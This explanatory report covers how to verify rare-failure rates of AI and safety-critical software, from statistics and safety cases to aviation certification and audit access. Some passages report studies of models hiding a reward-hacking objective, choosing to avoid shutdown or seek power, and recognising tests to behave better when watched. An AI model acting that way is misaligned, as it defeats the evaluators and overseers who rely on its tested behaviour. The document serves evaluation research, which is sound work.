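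For very rare failures, the tests barely change the verifier's starting belief. Suppose the limit is one miss in a million and the verifier is 80% sure that the rate is at most one in 10 million. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the system meets the limit is still 80%. Reaching 95% takes about 1.7 million clean tests. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. An observer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has even odds of running for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it before the tests.

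A developer's past successes give only limited support for a starting belief that its next system will be reliable enough. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, someone with no earlier opinion should put its chance of succeeding again at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it treats each new project as similar to the old ones.

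### Independent layers of protection

Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times will fail together once in a million times, if their failures are independent. A verifier could check each safeguard with about 3,000 tests, without having to observe a one-in-a-million event.

Butler and Finelli show how much the reliability of redundant software depends on its versions failing independently. In their example, three teams each write a version of the same program, and a computer runs all three once a second and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing could be as high as about 1% per hour.

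In the best-known test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed this.

Separate teams can make the same mistake, but Littlewood and Strigini also point out that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other versions are more likely to fail too. Suppose the clinic buys a second sorter from another company, and each sorter misses about 1% of urgent messages. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1 urgent message in 10,000. But suppose 1% of urgent messages are vague, and each sorter misses half of those and 0.5% of the rest. Even if the sorters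 have nothing else in common, both will miss about 1 urgent message in 400, or 25 times as many.

A second sorter still helps, because both sorters miss the same message much less often than either one misses a message. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly found clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions can be expected to improve reliability to some extent. But the clinic has to measure how often both sorters fail together, and if it needs that rate to be extremely low, it again has to count rare events. Butler and Finelli warn that a system could run for 100 years without a shared failure even if shared failures were 1,000 times more frequent than independence predicts.

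### Making rare failures easier to observe

Engineers can sometimes run tests faster than real use. Butler and Finelli compared two systems with the same reliability target, each tested at ten inputs a second. A system that normally receives ten inputs a second would take 1.14 million years to show its first failure. One that normally receives a single input a day would take 16 months, because each second of testing covers ten days of use.

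Most AI systems can also process inputs faster in testing than in use, and faster computers have made very long simulations practical. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is reliable. The clinic's verifier could run a million invented messages through the sorter overnight, but someone would still have to know which messages were urgent to mark the results.

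Engineers can also change the system so that it fails more often, then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose a language model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10 million tries, and an altered copy gives it once in 100. If the alteration makes every version of that answer 100,000 times more likely, each harmful answer from the copy counts as 1/100,000 of one from the original.

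In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) created such copies by adjusting the model's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they had estimated separately. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to make the copies. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is too imprecise for choosing between two similar systems, but precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

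The two models in the study were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so much sampling. The method measures how a model's answers vary for a fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover the range of prompts users send. If the altered copy rarely produces some common form of the harmful answer, the estimate will usually be too low.

Engineers can also estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of at least 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces at least 2,000, and one in ten of those produces at least 4,000. The chance of an answer of at least 4,000 words is then 1 in 1,000, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than 1 in 10. At each step, the tester makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest answers and keeps the changed prompts whose answers still reach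 the current length.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured very long answers on all 12 and repetitive answers on ten, and needed as few as 200 tests for an estimate. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model.

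But the prompts came from a mathematical recipe for combining words, and the estimates changed a lot when the researchers changed the recipe. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and say they do not show how often users will see the behaviour. The method also needs a behaviour that varies by degree, such as length. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent either deletes important data or doesn't, so testers may have no intermediate steps to follow.

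### Forecasting from the worst cases observed

Flood engineers use the highest floods on record to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood would be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to AI, using a few hundred test questions to try to predict what would happen when people asked tens of thousands.

A test question that gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability, p. They converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest scores. Under fairly general statistical conditions, the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fitted a line to the ten scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

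For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 typically has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the riskiest question in 10,000 has about a 0.6% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 2% chance.

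To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they measured the tested model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer, because that took much less computation than generating and grading many answers.

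The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 questions were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

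Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave it multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in open-ended use.

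The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of questions would cost too much. They think the line could extend that far, but no experiment has confirmed it. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and a line fitted to the old questions can't predict how often a new kind of attack will succeed.

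### Building a safety case

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. At the clinic, the main claim might be that the sorter is safe enough to use until 30 June. The argument divides this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Test results support the claim that the sorter misses at most 1% of urgent messages. Staff records support the claim that a nurse reads every remaining message by the next working day. The vendor's contract and update log support the claim that nobody will change the system in the meantime.

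Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons the argument could fail even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the vendor might keep its promise not to change the sorter while the company that supplies its language model changes the model. Once someone notices this, the clinic can ask the vendor to keep using the same model version or to repeat the tests after any change.

Safety cases let developers choose how to show that a system is safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, simplified its software rules and asked contractors to make a case that each system meets its goals. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and uses its crash data as a later check.

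Doubts accumulate over a long argument. Suppose an argument has five steps, all of which must hold, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. With ten such steps, it falls to about 60%. For the five-step argument, the chance is 95% if the doubts overlap completely and 75% if they never overlap. If a step fails, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, although the system may still be safe.

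Doubt about the argument also limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim. Suppose a developer argues in a safety case that a system fails once in a billion uses, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000. The overall chance of failure on the next use is then about one in 100,000, almost entirely because the argument might be wrong. Making the one-in-a-billion estimate more precise would hardly change this, so the developer would do better to have someone check the argument.

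### Safety cases for advanced AI

In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent working inside the company that developed it. The main claim was that the agent would not leak sensitive information. The evidence came from a test in which a red team built models to steal data and ran them against the company's safeguards. The argument works only if the red team tried as hard as a hostile model would, the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test. A reviewer has to judge all three conditions because the test results alone can't establish any of them.

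In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues studied how to measure confidence in such a case, using an argument that a model was not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They had language models play a panel of experts who estimated how likely each basic claim was to be true, then revised their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate, because models with similar training may share blind spots. Barrett and colleagues found confidence difficult to quantify, but trying to quantify it helped them improve the argument.

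In 2025, Anthropic reported on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. It rated the risk as very low but not negligible, without giving a number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, although it disagreed with parts of the argument. An outside reviewer's agreement is useful evidence, but a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million, and neither Anthropic nor METR could have checked such a number by testing.

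### The danger of one-sided arguments

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and left many of the hazards they had listed unresolved.

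Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with 27 programs, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, so that the people operating the equipment would read and use them. Supporters of safety cases also reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to attack, which a pile of test reports doesn't. This reply is convincing only if someone has the time, access and incentive to attack those claims. A company could pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release, and publish it alongside the safety case. An outside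 firm was supposed to check the Nimrod safety case independently, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do so properly.

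## How software certification sets the depth of testing

Testing alone can't show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation authorities also look at how the developer built and checked it.

### Levels A to E in aviation software

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a guidance document from the American standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Before anyone applies it, engineers study the whole system to work out the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. That effect sets the software's level, as Holloway and Graydon explain in *Explicate ’78* (2018). Each level has objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that the software's requirements follow from those of the larger system.

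The counts in the table below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. The last column follows the company's *DO-178C Guidance*. Each level from C up also includes the coverage of the levels below it.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition within a decision, shown to affect the outcome |
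| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every decision in the code, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement in the code, plus abnormal inputs |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | Every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, an objective needs independence when someone other than an item's author must verify the item. Published counts of the objectives that need independence vary, and some are three lower than others at every level from A to D.

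Level C adds most of the objectives, with 36 more than level D. Level A has only two more than level B. The top levels instead require more independent checking and more thorough tests.

The clinic could grade its sorter the same way. If nurses read every message within an hour anyway, an urgent message that the sorter misses waits an hour at most, and light checking may be enough. The same sorter with the same miss rate needs much more checking if the messages it marks non-urgent wait until Monday.

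A software level does not indicate how often the software fails. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) argues that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not apply to software, which is partly why aviation relies on measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised. The claim about statistical methods is too strong in general, but it is fair for targets as strict as those for flight software.

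### Four tests instead of eight

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low or descending fast, and its landing gear is up. The code has the form "(A or B) and C". Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

A tester could try only two of the combinations, all true and all false. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* uses the same expression to show that these two tests make each condition and the overall decision true once and false once. But a faulty program that checked only the landing gear would pass both tests.

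MC/DC also requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: low | B: descending fast | C: gear up | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is low, and the warning changes, so that condition affects the warning. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for descending fast, and tests 1 and 4 show it for the gear. Because one test can be used in several comparisons, the minimum for n conditions is n + 1 tests, according to LDRA, another toolmaker, while testing every combination would take 2^n. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

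The four tests would catch the mistake of writing "and" in place of "or", or the reverse, but would miss an error that made the warning sound when the aircraft is low or descending fast *but not both*. A program with that error gives the right answer in all four tests, yet gives no warning when the aircraft is low, descending fast and has its gear up. The all-true test from the weaker pair would have found the fault.

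Full coverage also can't reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, because there is no code for it. Under DO-178C, testers therefore write tests from the requirements and use code coverage afterwards to see what those tests missed. Unexercised code may point to a missing test or to a function that isn't in the requirements.

In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. NASA nevertheless requires 100% MC/DC for the safety-critical parts of its own software, and any exception needs approval.

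### The seven levels of the Common Criteria

Buyers of security products use a different scale, the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions, the threats they should resist and the conditions of use. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against that document, and a government body issues the certificate.

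| Level | Design evidence | Testing | Attack analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1 | Basic description of the interfaces | Laboratory tests some functions | Search for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Adds a basic design | Developer tests too; laboratory repeats a sample | Laboratory looks for weaknesses itself; attacker with basic ability |
| EAL3 | More detail on each subsystem | Developer tests all security interfaces and the subsystems | Same as EAL2 |
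| EAL4 | Adds a modular design and source code | Broadly the same as EAL3 | Somewhat abler attacker |
| EAL5 | Design in a structured notation | Developer tests individual modules | Attacker with moderate ability |
| EAL6 | Adds a mathematical model of the security policy | More rigorous check that the tests are complete | Attacker with high ability |
| EAL7 | Adds a mathematical specification and high-level design | Laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | Same as EAL6 |

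An attacker's ability here combines skill, time, equipment and knowledge of the product. The few products that have reached EAL7 include data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction and are simple enough to specify mathematically.

A buyer has to read the security target to learn what the laboratory examined, because the level indicates only how thorough the examination was. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the requirements behind it assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only casual or accidental attempts to break in. A computer connected to the internet faces much more serious attacks. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" would have learned little about that risk.

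Laboratories can also miss flaws in the functions they do examine. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues found that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated weak encryption keys, so that an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. Chips with the library had passed evaluation at EAL5 with additions, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the security firm NinjaLab, described another flaw in Infineon's library, which let someone with physical access and specialised equipment extract keys. About 80 high-level evaluations had missed it over 14 years. These cases show that many evaluations of similar products can miss the same flaw. They don't show that the evaluations are worthless, because nobody publishes a count of the flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed before certification.

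### Why many countries moved to fixed profiles

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that an evaluation could take a few months and cost about $100,000 at EAL2. At EAL4 it could take up to two years and cost several hundred thousand dollars. By then the vendor might have replaced the product. Results were also hard to compare, because two firewalls certified at the same level could have different security targets.

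The United States moved to protection profiles, which set out the threats, functions and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls. Its evaluators now aim to finish an evaluation within about six months. In 2014 the countries that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates made a similar change to their agreement. They had accepted certificates up to EAL4, but now accept them only up to EAL2 unless the product follows a profile they developed together. European countries still use the higher levels for smart cards, where attackers may have physical access to the device.

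Under a profile, the vendor no longer chooses the objective. A profile for medical message sorters could set the definition of "urgent", the highest acceptable miss rate and the way nurses label the test messages, so a clinic could compare two products directly. However, laboratories concentrate on the listed tests, and a new kind of failure may go unnoticed until someone revises the profile.

### Whether deeper certification means fewer defects

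Despite the money spent on these levels, there is little evidence that a higher one brings fewer defects. In 2000 Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson compared ordinary functional tests of a satellite's control software with the same tests plus those needed for MC/DC. The extra tests found important errors that the functional tests had missed, which favours MC/DC, but the study covered only one program.

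Andy German reported a less encouraging result in 2003 for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. British analysts found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between its level A and level B code, which they examined after the suppliers had finished their own checks under DO-178B, the previous version of the guidance. Most anomalies had no bearing on safety, so the two levels could still have differed in the faults that affect it.

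In 2024, Adam Janovsky and colleagues matched thousands of security certificates to a public database of vulnerabilities. Some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities on average. But the products that meet the most demanding requirements are often smart cards, which have much less code than an operating system and are harder for outsiders to examine, so they might have had fewer reported vulnerabilities even without a certificate. The GAO complained in 2006 that the American scheme had no good measures of its own effectiveness.

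Supporters of DO-178C can point to the safety record of airliners. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, argued in 2011 that the guidance appeared to work, although nobody could say exactly why. The safety record can't prove that it works, because airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and investigators who examine every serious accident, and no comparable fleet flies with unchecked software. RTCA and EUROCAE decided to revise DO-178B "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), because they thought the effort and the resulting confidence were already in balance, a view based on experienced judgement rather than measurement.

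Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, and found it hard to see why the evidence should support the conclusions. They also observed that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements being correct. Flawed requirements contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so more thorough coverage of the code would not have helped.

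### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

If the clinic's sorter is a neural network, its learned behavior is in its weights. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and almost every message runs through the same lines, so the network easily passes a conventional coverage test. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of each network they studied.

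*DeepXplore: Automated Whitebox Testing of Deep Learning Systems* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen value. Ten test inputs that ran all of a network's code covered no more than 34% of its neurons. Other researchers soon proposed stricter versions, including one modelled on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) introduced testing based on a network's internal structure.

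Later studies found neuron coverage a poor guide to test quality. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues reported that test sets with higher structural coverage did not reliably contain more of the natural inputs that a network got wrong. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues modified their test generation to raise neuron coverage, and the resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and were skewed towards particular answers.

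A likely reason is that a neuron has no agreed purpose. Each condition in the landing-gear warning comes from a requirement, so a tester knows what should happen when it changes. A neuron in the sorter may respond to chest pain, long sentences and several other unrelated things, so activating it in a test shows only that some message can activate it. These studies mostly used image classifiers much smaller than today's language models, so they don't rule out a better internal measure. But a verifier has no good reason to accept high neuron coverage as evidence that the sorter is safe.

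The older methods still suit the ordinary code around the network. If the sorter crashes or returns no score, the clinic's software should send the message to a nurse. A developer can write that as a requirement and test it with MC/DC.

### Covering the operating conditions

Testers can also check which situations the tests have covered. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made this coverage central to "learning assurance", its machine-learning counterpart to the development rules for conventional software. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that the developer defines an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned component should work.

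For the sorter, the conditions might be five languages, three message lengths, three positions for the main symptom, and whether the patient or a relative is writing. That makes 90 combinations. With 15 well-chosen messages, a tester could include every pair of values at least once, such as Spanish with the main symptom in the last line. This takes little effort and can reveal common situations that nobody has tested.

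It provides almost no evidence of how often the sorter fails, though. Supporting the 1% claim at 95% confidence for each combination separately would take 26,910 urgent messages (90 × 299). The list also includes only the conditions that someone thought of. EASA leaves much of this work to developers, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's use into conditions for the network inside it.

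### Proving small properties

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined range, including inputs that testers would not think to try. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied this idea to an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, which used 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each neuron is either on, passing along a positive value, or off, outputting zero. Fixing the state of every neuron reduces a network to linear equations. A network has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, so their solver rules out as many as it can together and examines cases separately only when necessary.

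The researchers proved that one network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. The solver found an input that violated another property, which gave the developers a specific fault to examine. Some checks ran out of time, even on networks this small.

Better solvers have since handled larger networks, but a proof also needs a property that can be expressed in numbers, as "near and approaching from the left" easily can. Nobody has a formula for "this message describes an urgent medical problem", so a verifier can't prove anything equivalent about the sorter. It might prove something narrower, such as that small changes to the network's numerical inputs never change its answer, but the sorter could have that property and still be consistently wrong.

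### Aviation's rules for machine learning

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report concluded that existing aviation standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems (Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*). One reason, according to EASA (2026), is that developers of conventional software break requirements down until they can write code for each one, but learned behaviour may be hard to describe that way, and a verifier can't separate that behaviour from the training data.

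The committee is writing a standard for aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). A draft went out for comment in August 2025, when the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), are due in June 2027.

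EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people:

| EASA level | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Works with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

These levels, unlike A to E, do not grade severity. A level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice could still contribute to a catastrophe. EASA wants the amount of evidence to reflect both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool that engineers use may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

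EASA published guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a new issue of the guidance that adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The binding rules are less advanced. The agency published its first proposal for them in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people, and comments closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

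### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards, ISO/IEC 42119, on testing AI systems of all kinds. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), an overview published in November 2025, adapts existing software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on risk. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) calls the series the start of "a new era", but SGS sells testing services based on it, and most of the other parts were still in preparation at the time.

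Part 3 covers formal proofs, simulation and statistical evaluation. ISO/IEC put a final draft to a vote that ended in September 2025, sent it back to the committee in October, and registered a second draft in February 2026. The 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) presents these methods as a complement to testing and does not prescribe one approach for every system. It also warns that a system's surroundings can change so much that testers no longer know what the right result is. For example, developers first tested driverless cars among human drivers, but the right behaviour may differ once most other cars are driverless.

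Part 7, on red teaming, became a project in April 2025. Singapore proposed Part 8, which would standardise how testers benchmark and red-team generative AI. It is the part closest to chatbot testing. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that the committee would discuss Part 8 in April 2026.

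## How the verifier's access limits what can be concluded

A tester can follow every recommended procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion if the company withholds the evidence that matters. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. METR, the non-profit evaluator, read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

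METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on this private version and other non-public data. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had only the public version could not have learned from it how close the estimate was to two.

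### What each kind of access makes testable

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, who can send queries to a product and read its answers. That access is enough to test a claim about how the product behaves, such as the clinic's claim that its sorter misses at most 1% of urgent messages. But answers alone don't show why a product behaves well. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may not know how, its developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer.

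Access to a version of the model without safeguards lets the verifier test the claim that the model doesn't know enough to help with dangerous tasks. If the claim is true, a broken filter does little harm. If it is false, the product's safety depends on its safeguards, and the verifier should spend more effort attacking them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A verifier with access to these reasoning traces can test the claim that a model's false answers were honest mistakes. A trace in which the model plans to mislead the user is strong evidence against that claim, while the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence for it, because models don't always write down what influenced them.

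A verifier who has the model's weights can test whether a thief could easily remove the safeguards. The verifier retrains a copy of the model for a few hours and checks whether it still refuses dangerous requests. This test is not possible with query access alone.

If the vendor trained the clinic's sorter on the 299 test messages, the sorter may have memorised the answers, and its perfect score would be weak evidence of how well it sorts new messages. A verifier could not detect this by rerunning the test, but might by searching the training data.

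In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment on how much access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. The experiment was small, and the training data was unusually revealing because it included documents describing the errors. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons of auditors with different access.

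Internal documents let a verifier check whether a company's evidence supports its published conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The sample was also too small to show much, because even if 16 randomly chosen people all answer "no", as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

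A verifier can interview staff to check whether they follow the procedures in those documents. The clinic's policy might require a doctor to review missed messages every month, while the nurses say the last review was in March. Staff may be less frank when their employer can find out what they said, so the verifier should use interviews partly to learn which records to request.

One kind of access can't always replace another. A verifier with a model's weights but no usage logs could show that the model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether anyone has used it for one.

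### When a model recognises a test

The sample-size calculations assume that a system responds to tests as it would to real requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of certain requests in real use, but recognises nine tests in ten and gives no harmful answers on those. It then fails only 0.5% of tests. Its chance of passing 299 tests without a failure is 22%, compared with about 1 in 5 million if it recognised none of them.

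More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. After 100,000 tests, the verifier would have a very precise estimate of 0.5%, but the rate in real use would still be ten times higher. A model that recognised every test would pass no matter how many the verifier ran.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. The true share may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed some of the model's internal signals associated with recognising tests, and in some cases it then behaved worse. An outsider who could only query the model could not have run this experiment.

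Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

A verifier can respond by looking for evidence from situations that the model is less likely to recognise as tests. Records of real use are one source, although someone still has to detect any misbehaviour in them. The verifier can also use those records to write more realistic tests, or check whether rewards in training might have taught the model to behave well only when watched. The verifier needs the company's help to do any of this.

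### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table describes the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system's properties | Much of the information the company provides | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
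| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, using more non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Nothing that could hide such deception | Not yet feasible |

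The grade also depends on duration, because auditors need time to request records, notice what is missing and ask again. The engagements that evaluators began at Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026 range from six weeks to about four months.

Higher levels also require more demanding methods. At the lower levels, an auditor can test a system and check the company's account of it. To rule out deception, an auditor would need ways to confirm that the company had not hidden a model, a training run or a set of records. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on such methods, and suggest that the leading companies take part in early trials.

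METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, along with other non-public material.

No completed audit appears to be labeled AAL-2, but METR has since done two assessments that come closer to that level. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Later in 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 people to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

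Both assessments went well beyond testing a product, but each covered a much narrower range of risks than Brundage and colleagues propose. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. A narrow audit can still be very useful, but calling it AAL-2 because of its access alone might lead readers to make an abstraction error and think the auditor had examined the whole company.

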